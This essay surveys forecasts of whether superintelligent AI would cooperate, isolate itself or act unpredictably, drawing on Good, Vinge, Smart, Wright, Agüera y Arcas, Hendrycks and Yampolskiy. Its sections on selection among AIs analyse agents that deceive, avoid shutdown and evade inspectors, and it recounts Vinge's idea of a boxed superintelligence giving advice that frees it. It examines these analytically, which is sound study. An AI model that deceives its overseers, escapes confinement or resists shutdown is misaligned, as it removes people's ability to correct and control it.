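# Whether Advanced AI Would Become Cooperative, Isolated or Unpredictable

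## What the question asks and where it came from

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what a machine far more intelligent than any human would value, and how it would treat people and other machines. The dispute is almost as old as the electronic computer. Some writers expect advanced AI to settle into lasting cooperation with people and other AIs, because each side will need the other. Others expect it to keep to itself and need nobody. Still others hold that no one can know beforehand what it would want. Many critics think the whole argument rests on a mistaken belief that machine intelligence will soon surpass human understanding.

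### Terms

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and, although they can do things no individual can, they do worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. He left open whether a superintelligence would run on a computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. His definition also doesn't specify motives, and the social skills it requires can be used to swindle people. Whether great intelligence brings good aims is a separate dispute about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any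 final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake).

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms and data behind their successors, and the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design better chips, which take many months to reach data centres in quantity. In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories, which takes years. A loop keeps speeding up if doubling its input more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the one before. Otherwise, progress jumps when AI takes over the work and then slows again. Setting aside obstacles such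 as regulation and conflict, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, and about 90% that all three loops together would.

How much an AI, or its owners, would need anyone else also depends on which feedback loops drive the explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to concentrate power among those who own the chips and algorithms, while one that also needs factories and raw materials would spread power across many more firms and countries.

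The singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted uses of the word into three schools. One expects technology to accelerate so smoothly that forecasters can predict when future inventions will arrive. Another, which he named the "event horizon" school, holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being equally smart. The third expects an intelligence explosion. He observed that the three ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 has to assume that the smarter minds that emerge before then will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trend.

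Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More repeats his 1990 definition, which covers philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life past its present human form. *Introduction—The transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2014) gives a more concrete definition that names the elimination of ageing and the enhancement of human intellect, bodies and psychology. Transhumanists made up much of the early audience for the singularity, but a person can want a longer life and a better memory without having any opinion about machines, or can expect a singularity and dread it. Bostrom points out in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence being feasible.

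Researchers can now test these questions mostly on language models. Developers pretrain such a model by having it predict the next fragment of text throughout a very large body of writing. They then shape it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Any values the model appears to have therefore come partly from human writing and partly from what its graders rewarded.

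### Three forecasts and three questions

The forecast of cooperative interdependence joins two ideas. Cooperation means acting for joint benefit when acting alone could bring a party more. Interdependence means that each party needs the others to survive or succeed. Neither guarantees the other. An employer and a striking workforce need each other but still fight, and a traveller tips at a restaurant she will never visit again. Writers who make this forecast usually think that mutual need will cause cooperation and sustain it, which requires the need to last.

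Isolation here means that an AI acts without needing or caring about other minds. It might dominate them, leave them alone, or have been trained in a process that never involved them. The extreme case is a singleton, a single decision-maker with the highest authority in the world and no rival able to check it.

Unlike the other two forecasts, unpredictability concerns what people can know about the machine rather than how it will behave. It can mean that nobody yet knows what a superintelligence would value, or, more strongly, that nobody could find out, however much they studied the matter. If the stronger claim is true, there would be little point in trying to influence the outcome.

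These forecasts can overlap. An AI could be stable, predictable and hostile if it kept one goal for centuries and that goal left no room for people. AIs could cooperate with one another but not with people, as the members of a cartel cooperate at their customers' expense. Or an AI could be a good partner to people for reasons no forecaster had thought of.

Much of the confusion comes from running three questions together:

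1. Do different AI systems come to hold the same values as one another?
2. Does one system keep its values across situations, through retraining, and when it modifies itself?
3. With whom does a system cooperate: people, other AIs, both or neither?

The phrase "value convergence" adds to the confusion because writers use it both for different systems arriving at the same values and for a single system's values becoming stable over time. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If every advanced AI came to want as much computing power as possible for itself, their values would have converged, but they would compete for the same chips. Whether systems with the same values can cooperate depends largely on whether those values refer to the system that holds them. Two systems that both want to eliminate malaria can work together, but two that each want to be in charge cannot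 both succeed. Systems with different values can also cooperate, as a buyer and a seller do.

Stable values (values that stay the same across situations, retraining and self-modification) are also not always good. They make a well-meaning system dependable, but they make one with the wrong goals very hard to correct. If a system's values drift, its good conduct this year is weak evidence of how it will behave next year.

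### From von Neumann to Smart

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. He did not date the conversation or quote it exactly. As he reported it, the remark concerned technology and human life in general and did not mention thinking machines, so it offers little support for any forecast about their values.

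The British statistician I. J. Good introduced machines to the discussion in a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed educating a machine much as people raise a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement, then teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better replacement for itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing. He did not ask whether its values would survive the improvement.

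The same essay contains one of the earliest forecasts of cooperation between AIs. Good feared that separate machines might come into conflict, and he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. But he thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine for efficiency, since machines that share information quickly can act as one, without the slow discussions of a human committee. His argument leaves out the possibility that the two machines might have incompatible goals. It also shows how similar cooperation and isolation can be. Good wrote that if the machines communicated closely enough, whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition. Complete cooperation would then have produced a singleton, and people's prospects would have depended on what the merged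 machine was for and whether the United Nations could control it.

Three years later, Good (1965) wrote the passage that most later writers quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Everything in dispute about values concerns whether the machine would meet that condition, and Good's argument for the explosion gives no reason to expect that it would. Davidson and colleagues end their quotation of the passage just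 before this condition.

Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would devise, but he supposed that people would probably build the first one in their own image. He also proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge paraphrased in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge admired the idea but reported that most of his friends did not believe it, because the benefit of following it is so hard to state.

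Vinge made the singularity famous. In *Technological Singularity*, the shorter version of the same essay, Vinge (1993) tied the word to the creation of superhuman minds and argued that their arrival would make the future impossible for humans to forecast. Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on that idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. In that exchange, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and the second was that it would bring advances "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The phrase "less understandable" allows for degrees and is much weaker than "unknowable".

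By 2001 the futurist John Smart accepted the singularity but rejected the idea that what follows it is unknowable. According to Edge's *John Smart*, he had set up the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) expected technological change to become effectively instantaneous, from the standpoint of present-day humans, some 20 to 140 years later. He noted that others had proposed that events after that point must be "future-incomprehensible", adding only "though we disagree". He does not explain why, and a few paragraphs later he claims that biological humans will be unable to understand the computer-driven world meaningfully unless they make some transition to "transhumanity". This seems to conflict with his earlier statement, but the two are consistent if Smart meant that people can foresee the broad course of events without following the detail.

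A talk Smart gave at Stanford two years later supports that reading. In Peter Chou's notes on the talk, *Understanding the Singularity* (2003), Smart concedes that much of the future is unpredictable but calls special subsets of it extremely predictable. His main example is the steady fall in the price of computing. He listed unknowability as just one of seven concepts that people bundle into the technological singularity. He also expected the machine intelligence of about 2060 to be "highly ethically constrained", a hope he drew from a wider theory of evolution and development. But a machine's ethics are much harder to forecast than the price of computing, and a smooth cost curve can show roughly when a certain amount of computing will be affordable without showing what goals the machine running on it will have.

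### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so every argument about its values has to reach across from something else.

Evolutionary history, the oldest record available, includes several major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once reproduced separately joined into a larger whole, as cells did in animals. Cooperation arose in these cases without anyone planning it, but they all come from one planet. AI systems also do not descend from one another as organisms do, because developers choose what to keep and copy.

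Philosophical argument can cover minds that nobody has built, but it is better at showing what is possible than what is probable. A philosopher may establish that a brilliant mind could have a monstrous or trivial goal without showing how often training would produce such a mind. Game theorists can be more precise, working out when cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. But their answer depends on the payoffs and powers they assume, and nobody knows what powers a superintelligence would have.

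Critics of the singularity question whether the forecast's assumptions about growth hold up and why people find it attractive. They can point to some predicted dates that have failed, such as Good's 1978. Vinge's forecast is still open, since he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. A successful criticism removes a reason to expect runaway AI progress, but it leaves open what a slower, more ordinary AI would value.

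Experiments on models are useful because other researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. But the models are not superintelligent, and they may behave differently when they recognise a test. A model's stated values can also differ from its behaviour when it has tools and a task. Observing deployed systems avoids some of this artificiality, but researchers have less control because many things change at once. People also report failures more often than uneventful days. Deployed systems work for people who can retrain them or switch them off, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system that nobody could switch off would behave.

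## Arguments from evolution for a cooperative future

Smart hopes for ethical machines because he believes that living systems cooperate more as they grow more complex, so AI should in time be more cooperative than anything before it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, reaches a similar forecast from the mergers that produced complex cells and animals, and the journalist Robert Wright does so from the growth of human societies. All three use the past as evidence by treating AI as the continuation of a very old process, but their forecasts fail if AI differs from its predecessors in ways that affect cooperation.

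### Smart's theory

Biologists use "evolution" for changes in a population over many generations and "development" for the growth of one organism from egg to adult. Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, extends both words to every complex system. In his usage, evolutionary processes are experimental, divergent and unpredictable. Developmental processes are conservative and converge on predictable results, as when identical twins separated at birth grow up alike. He thinks both operate at once, with development setting limits within which chance plays out. For example, he says police can forecast crime figures block by block, though nobody can foresee a particular assault.

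His argument for good machines has four steps:

1. A developing system becomes more stable and predictable as it matures. Adults are easier to predict than children, and embryos fail far more often than adults.
2. Life on Earth, and perhaps the universe itself, develops as well as evolves, so some outcomes are close to inevitable on any planet like ours. Machine intelligence is one of them.
3. Networks of living things last and improve, while individuals, species and empires come and go. Mass extinctions killed most species but, he says, destroyed little genetic diversity. After Rome fell, science moved to the Middle East and water wheels spread across Europe.
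4. Ethics and empathy hold networks together and grow with a network's complexity. Machine networks will become more complex than human ones, and therefore more ethical.

Only the first step has much support from biology. The forecast about AI depends on the last step, which relies on histories such as Steven Pinker's that describe people becoming less violent towards one another over the centuries. Smart says the reasons for that trend are still unclear, which makes it hard to know whether they would apply to machines. He also admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". A system can also become predictable without becoming good, as a tyrant can when his habits settle with age.

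Alex, a commenter who debated Smart below the essay, also pointed out that the brain sheds connections as it matures, so its network becomes simpler while its behaviour becomes more predictable. Smart agreed that complexity can fall with age, but said he had meant the stability of regulation. But if stability can rise while complexity falls, the growing complexity of machines is a poor reason to expect them to be well regulated, let alone kind.

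In 2021 Smart thought general AI was still many decades away. But in an essay for the collection *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Smart (2026) declared that AI had begun to improve itself and that the world had entered the "Symbiocene", the philosopher Glenn Albrecht's name for an era of symbiosis between people and the rest of nature. The essay is more useful than the cosmology because in it Smart names mechanisms that could make AI cooperative.

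One is what he calls the "95/5 rule". In a healthy complex system, he says, about 95% of what happens looks random and is controlled locally, while about 5% is predictable and controlled from the top. He credits the ratio to his own research and does not explain how to count the two parts. The rule would also offer little reassurance if the central 5% included the power to switch off the rest.

The second mechanism is domestication. Smart argues that people are selecting AIs to be symbiotic, much as they once domesticated animals, by retiring systems that are not symbiotic enough and cannot be repaired. He adds that fragile or rogue AIs are useless to the people and systems around them, and that AIs increasingly audit other AIs for bias and deception. This kind of selection works on dogs, but only for traits the breeder can see, and only while the breeder does the choosing.

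Smart also expects two kinds of AI to check each other. Companies and governments run large centralised systems, while individuals will have personal AIs that know their values and act for them. Millions of personal AIs would push back against a central system that overreached, and the central systems would have the computing power to detect and stop a malicious personal AI. This balance depends on personal AIs becoming strong enough. Smart attributes to the research group Epoch AI an estimate that decentralised AI computing is growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the large platforms, and a projection that local AI will overtake centralised AI by 2031. At those rates the local side would gain about a thousandfold on the central side in five years, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the rates hold. Smart also expects personal AIs to run soon in private clouds provided by the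 major AI companies, which would put them on infrastructure controlled by the companies they are supposed to check.

### Major evolutionary transitions

Smart's sequence of networks, from cells to animals to culture to AI, loosely follows a more exact idea in biology. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major evolutionary transitions, beginning with molecules that came to share a compartment and ending with human societies that use language. Agüera y Arcas sets out their three defining features in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025):

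1. Units that could once reproduce separately join into a larger unit, which can reproduce only as a whole.
2. The parts divide the labour among themselves, and specialisation makes the whole more efficient.
3. New ways of storing and passing on information arise, which give natural selection something new to work on.

The classic example of cooperation in evolution is the complex cell, which arose when one single-celled organism took in a bacterium that survived inside it. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply animal and plant cells with usable energy. They can no longer live alone, and most of their genes have moved into the cell's nucleus. An ant colony shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Workers forage and tend the larvae but leave breeding to the queen, and scent signals coordinate thousands of ants that would soon die alone.

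Agüera y Arcas extends the list into human history. Farming bound people to crops and livestock, cities bound them to one another, and steam engines and then electricity bound them to machines. He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle with no tools and return three days later with baskets of food. He argues that a New Yorker could no more survive alone than a cell taken from a human body. If a nuclear explosion in space destroyed electronics across the United States, the Pirahã would not notice, but most supply chains would stop and large numbers of Americans would die.

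He sees AI as another such transition because it forms new partnerships between people and machines, and because artificial systems that model the world as brains do will soon outnumber people. He doesn't expect a struggle over who is in charge. Dominance hierarchies, he argues, let quarrelsome animals of one species avoid constant fights over food and mates. AIs don't compete with people for either, and they depend on people, crops and human culture even more than people do.

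AI fits two of the three features well. People and machines already divide work between them, and a trained model is a new way to store and copy information. The feature concerning reproduction fits badly, because people can still have children without AI and computer chips never reproduced on their own. From farming onwards, Agüera y Arcas is really describing populations that have grown too large to feed themselves without their crops or machines. This interdependence is looser than a mitochondrion's, and it can end. AI needs people today because people mine the metals, staff the chip factories and repair the power lines. Robots that could do all of this would remove the need, and the chip production loop of an intelligence explosion would require such robots.

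### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (March 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that the idea of a single mind lifting itself to godlike power is "almost certainly wrong". Earlier leaps in intelligence, they argue, came from new forms of society rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence increased with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations, so no individual had to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored intelligence in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economic role of the system he served. Language models learn from the written record of this social activity. They therefore expect the next leap to be social too, with billions of people and even more AI agents working in shifting teams, and with growth that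 resembles a city's.

Developers now correct models one at a time, much as a parent corrects a child, and Evans and colleagues doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They propose institutions instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles, and AI agents could have similar roles and rules. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether another branch of government had used its own systems lawfully. The designers would deliberately build in conflict and oversight, as the founders of the United States did, so that no concentration of intelligence regulated itself.

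The paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the appearance of a new social unit that thinks, not the feedback loop that Good described. Language and writing spread through human groups because no human can rewrite her own brain or make a thousand copies of herself. AI agents can be copied, as the paper notes, so the next leap in intelligence may not have to be social as past ones were. Copying also weakens the link between the number of agents and their diversity, since a million copies of one model might share every blind spot and every goal. Nor does having many agents guarantee cooperation, just as having many states did not prevent Europe from going to war in 1914.

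The paper's main experimental support comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers suspected that the long chains of thought that reasoning models write before answering resemble conversations. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) and four ordinary models trained to follow instructions. Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in the output: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them.

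The reasoning models did this far more, even after the researchers adjusted for their longer chains. DeepSeek-R1's output was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than output from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same ancestor, and about 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. The judge also found distinct "voices" within a chain. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical checker and an associative thinker who recalled similar reactions.

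To test whether conversation improves reasoning, Kim and colleagues broke a smaller model's internal activity into thousands of features and found one that becomes active at expressions of surprise in dialogue, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model's reasoning contained more self-questioning and more changes of perspective, but also more checking of answers, which explains part of the gain. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped much less, raising accuracy about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unconnected with conversation.

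A training experiment examined where the habit comes from. The researchers rewarded a small model (3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network) for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for sounding like a conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives also increased. In another test, the researchers first trained some models on dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue group reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. In a second family of models, the gap was wider, 40% to 18% after 150 steps.

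These are real effects, and the head-start comparison is especially good evidence because both groups saw the same problems. But the causal evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and an AI judge counted the voices. When the researchers tested that judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. So Evans and colleagues claim more than the experiments support when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems.

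The larger difficulty for the forecast of cooperation is that the voices have no conflicting interests. They share one network and one reward, so they all benefit from a right answer. Even so, reconciliation hardly increased during the reward training, and the researchers took this to mean that the approaches were competing rather than combining. The result may even favour isolation. People need colleagues partly because it is hard to argue sincerely against oneself, so a model that can produce its own sceptics has one less reason to need others.

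### Wright's version from history

Wright made the historical case in his book *Nonzero* (2000). Its introduction, republished as *The Storm Before the Calm* (Wright, 2001), borrows game theory's distinction between zero-sum games such as tennis, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and non-zero-sum games, where both can gain or both can lose. The Apollo 13 astronauts were in an extreme non-zero-sum game as they tried to bring their damaged spacecraft home, because the outcome would be equally good or bad for all three.

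Wright sees one pattern repeating over at least 15,000 years. A new technology makes new kinds of mutually useful exchange possible. People then develop social structures that let them benefit from these exchanges, and they come to depend on one another in larger groups, from the hunter-gatherer village to the global economy. He finds the same pattern in the joining of genes, cells and animals. He calls the result "destiny" but means only that it is very likely. He writes that a poppy seed's destiny is to become a poppy, though some seeds end up on bagels, and that humanity could still blow up the world.

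Wright's argument is weaker when applied to AI, because he says those social structures arise for reasons "grounded ultimately in human nature". People want trade, status, allies and safety, they resent cheats, and they can neither copy themselves nor live for ever. Nobody knows whether AIs would respond to the same opportunities with the same institutions, so the pattern Wright describes is better evidence of how people will use AI than of how AIs will treat people.

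Wright himself treats non-zero-sum situations as an opportunity that people can waste, and has not relied on the pattern to deliver a good result. His new book, *The God Test*, applies a similar argument to AI, as Scialabba (2026) observes in a review. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) discussed the book's claim that AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life, and that people will need new forms of international governance to meet it. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, he more bluntly called the idea of an existential AI race with China a "suicidal ideology". He took some hope from renewed talks between the two countries.

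### Survivors and small samples

Looking only at successes can lead to survivorship bias, the error of judging from the cases that lasted and ignoring those that didn't. In 2021, Alex raised this objection to Smart, who had taken the higher failure rate of embryos than of adults as a sign that development grows more stable. Alex answered that serious genetic defects kill embryos early, so adults are the ones that never had those defects. He compared the problem to deciding where to armour warplanes. Planes that return have holes where a plane can be hit and still fly, so the armour should go where they have none.

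Smart replied that he was describing a survival curve, which gives the odds of surviving onward from each age, and that those odds improve until maturity. He accepted that the early loss of defective embryos might contribute to this, but suspected that the mature organism's regulation mattered more.

This answer is reasonable for organisms, because biologists can watch many embryos and count the deaths, but nobody can do that with civilisations. Historians who look back on an unbroken line of progress must belong to a line that survived, and they would see the same thing whether such lines are robust or just lucky. Smart's handling of Rome makes his theory even harder to test. Alex pointed out that western Europe took more than a thousand years to recover, and Smart answered that the network had kept progressing elsewhere. If progress anywhere counts as success, hardly any disaster short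 of extinction could count against his theory.

The list of major transitions has the same weakness. It includes only mergers that lasted, and nobody knows how many others fell apart or ended with one partner digesting the other, so eight successes don't show how likely a ninth is. The eight are also not independent, since most depended on earlier ones. Animals, for instance, are made of the complex cells that an earlier transition produced. Agüera y Arcas himself calls the first three entries on the list speculative.

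A handful of cases from evolution is enough to prove that rivals can become permanent partners without a planner or goodwill. These cases also suggest when this can happen. A mitochondrion and its cell stay together because neither can reproduce without the other. An animal's cells cooperate largely because they grew from one egg and carry nearly the same genes. People and AIs currently have neither bond, so the biological cases are a better reason to ask what could replace those bonds than to assume that cooperation will follow.

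### Parts and parasites

If people and machines merged into a larger whole, that whole could succeed through cooperation while some of its parts did badly, as has happened before in evolution. The free-living ancestor of the mitochondrion became a component of other cells, and most worker ants never reproduce. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes bacteria that live in chains, where roughly every tenth cell kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen.

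There are milder examples in human history. In the Antikythera chapter, Agüera y Arcas cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who asked whether people domesticated wheat or wheat domesticated people. Farming allowed far more humans to exist, but according to Scott it also damaged their health and freedom for most of the past ten thousand years. Agüera y Arcas remarks that nobody thinks battery chickens are winners just because there are so many of them.

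Losing independence can leave people better off. City dwellers depend on strangers for almost everything, and most live longer and more comfortably than their farming ancestors did. But Agüera y Arcas attributes part of the improvement in workers' lives during the twentieth century to unions, and a union's power comes from its members' ability to stop work that somebody needs done. People whose work AI had made unnecessary would not have that power. They might still need the machines for food, medicine and electricity, and their welfare would then depend on the goals of the machines or their owners.

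Dependence can also last for ages without producing cooperation. The lancet liver fluke, one of Hendrycks's examples, lives in the livers of grazing animals. It gets there by infecting an ant and making it climb a blade of grass, where a cow or sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke depends on hosts that would be much better off without it. A cuckoo likewise leaves its eggs for other birds to raise and spends the time it saves finding food and laying more eggs. Wright conceded that history contains plenty of parasites and claimed only that mutual benefit outweighs parasitism in the long run. That may be true overall even while parasites harm particular hosts.

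Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that its owners are unwilling to give it up. The second survives whether or not it is still worth having, even if nobody designed it to do harm.

### Selection among AIs

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Smart that evolution will shape AI but draws the opposite conclusion. Natural selection can occur without genes, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Competition between companies and between armies would then favour agents that deceive, gain power and avoid shutdown, because these traits help agents spread.

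He goes through the usual biological explanations of cooperation and finds that each could leave people out:

- Reciprocity lasts as long as the other party has something to offer. People rarely bother to cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AIs might find people equally unrewarding, though they could still trade favours with one another.
- Kin selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness, *b* the benefit to the relative and *c* the cost to the helper. People are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and look how they treat cows.
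- Group selection rewards groups whose members help each other, but often makes them harsher to outsiders, as with rival troops of chimpanzees. A group made up only of AIs might also outperform a mixed one.

The last point challenges Evans and colleagues' argument that diverse groups of people and machines will think best. Hendrycks agrees that a varied jury can beat a single expert, but not if the jury is made up of adults and toddlers.

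He defines selfishness too broadly, as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense, but a tractor would also qualify, and such a broad definition makes it easy to predict a future full of selfish machines. Selection can also favour usefulness to people, as it did with wheat and dogs. But what Smart says about domestication needs correcting too, because selection favours AIs that appear useful as well as those that are.

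The Price equation, the general description of selection to which Hendrycks appeals, helps to locate the disagreement:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄

Let z measure how far an AI acts in people's interests, and let w be the number of copies or successors it leaves. The left side of the equation is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next, and w̄ is the average number of successors. The covariance term is positive if AIs that serve people leave more successors, as Smart expects, and negative if ruthless ones do, as Hendrycks expects. The other term covers changes in z between an AI and its successors. AI differs from wild animals here because developers can retrain each new model to increase z, provided they can measure it.

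Hendrycks contrasts agents told never to break the law with agents told not to get caught. As a made-up example, suppose the second kind makes up a tenth of the market, and firms copy it 20% more often in each generation because it earns more. After 20 generations it would make up about four fifths. But if inspectors caught and retired a quarter of these agents in every generation, their relative growth would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and their share would shrink. Domestication therefore works only if inspectors catch more than one in six per generation. The agents that escape are likely to be the ones best at hiding, which makes the next generation harder to inspect.

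Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed either. He suggests better training incentives, internal safeguards that work like a conscience, and coalitions in which cooperative agents restrain those that exploit others. He also notes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could reduce the competitive pressure itself. Companies and governments would have to agree to it even though each could gain by refusing.

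## Predictions of an isolated or unpredictable superintelligence

Smart and Hendrycks disagree about where selection will take AI, but both assume that past patterns will still hold once machines are smarter than the people studying them. Vinge doubted this, and in *The Coming Technological Singularity* he described the arrival of superhuman minds as a point "where our models must be discarded". Other writers think they can predict the outcome quite well. They expect isolation, either because one machine will take control of everything or because advanced minds will withdraw and leave the rest of the universe alone.

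### Unpredictable actions

Vinge drew his evidence partly from his own trade, science fiction. He reported that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology might do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now even their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something they could not imagine.

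Vinge supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection tests a new behaviour by whether animals live or die by it, whereas people can imagine the outcome and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. He thought the difference would involve more than speed, and doubted that a dog with a very fast mind would gain any human insight even from a thousand years of dog life. By the same reasoning, human forecasters could not understand a superhuman mind just by taking more time.

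Yet Vinge went on to predict that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves, which is close to the opposite of isolation. He also predicted that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge argued that within a few of its own years, it could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. So even in 1993 he thought people could foresee some things, which fits his later retreat from "unknowable" to "less understandable".

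The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offered a proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to reach its goals, even when they know the goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by working out what the superintelligence would do and doing it.
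3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy's argument shows that a person cannot predict every decision a superintelligence makes, but it does not rule out predicting most of them, or all the ones that matter. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence would make moves that a child could foresee. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no single method can decide for every program whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. This theorem is similarly limited, because engineers can still prove things about particular programs.

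### What chess shows

Yampolskiy uses Deep Blue and AlphaZero to illustrate how a system's actions can be unpredictable when its outcomes are predictable. Their programmers knew that the systems would try to win but did not know which moves they would make.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the score A can expect from a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

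E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player, used ratings to estimate their own chances as 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. Such estimates are crude when the rating gap is this large. By the same formula, Carlsen could expect to score about 2% against the chess program Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. He could predict that he would probably lose, even though he could not say how the program would beat him.

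The prediction works because everyone knows Stockfish's goal and the rules limit its moves. No program, however strong, can win with a lone king against a king and queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It predicts, for instance, that any power source a superintelligence built would be one people had at least considered, because the physics of energy production is so well understood. The physicist Michael Nielsen had similarly proposed, in reply to Vinge, that forecasters begin with what the laws of physics rule out.

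Bostrom went further in his reply, which Yampolskiy quotes. He thought economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of superintelligent agents if several of them competed. He also thought that because people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, and it would then arrange the world to suit those values. Forecasting the future would largely mean working out what the superintelligence's creators were likely to care about. This argument extends the chess example from a single game to the whole world, but it holds only if the machine's values follow from its makers' intentions.

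### Unpredictable values

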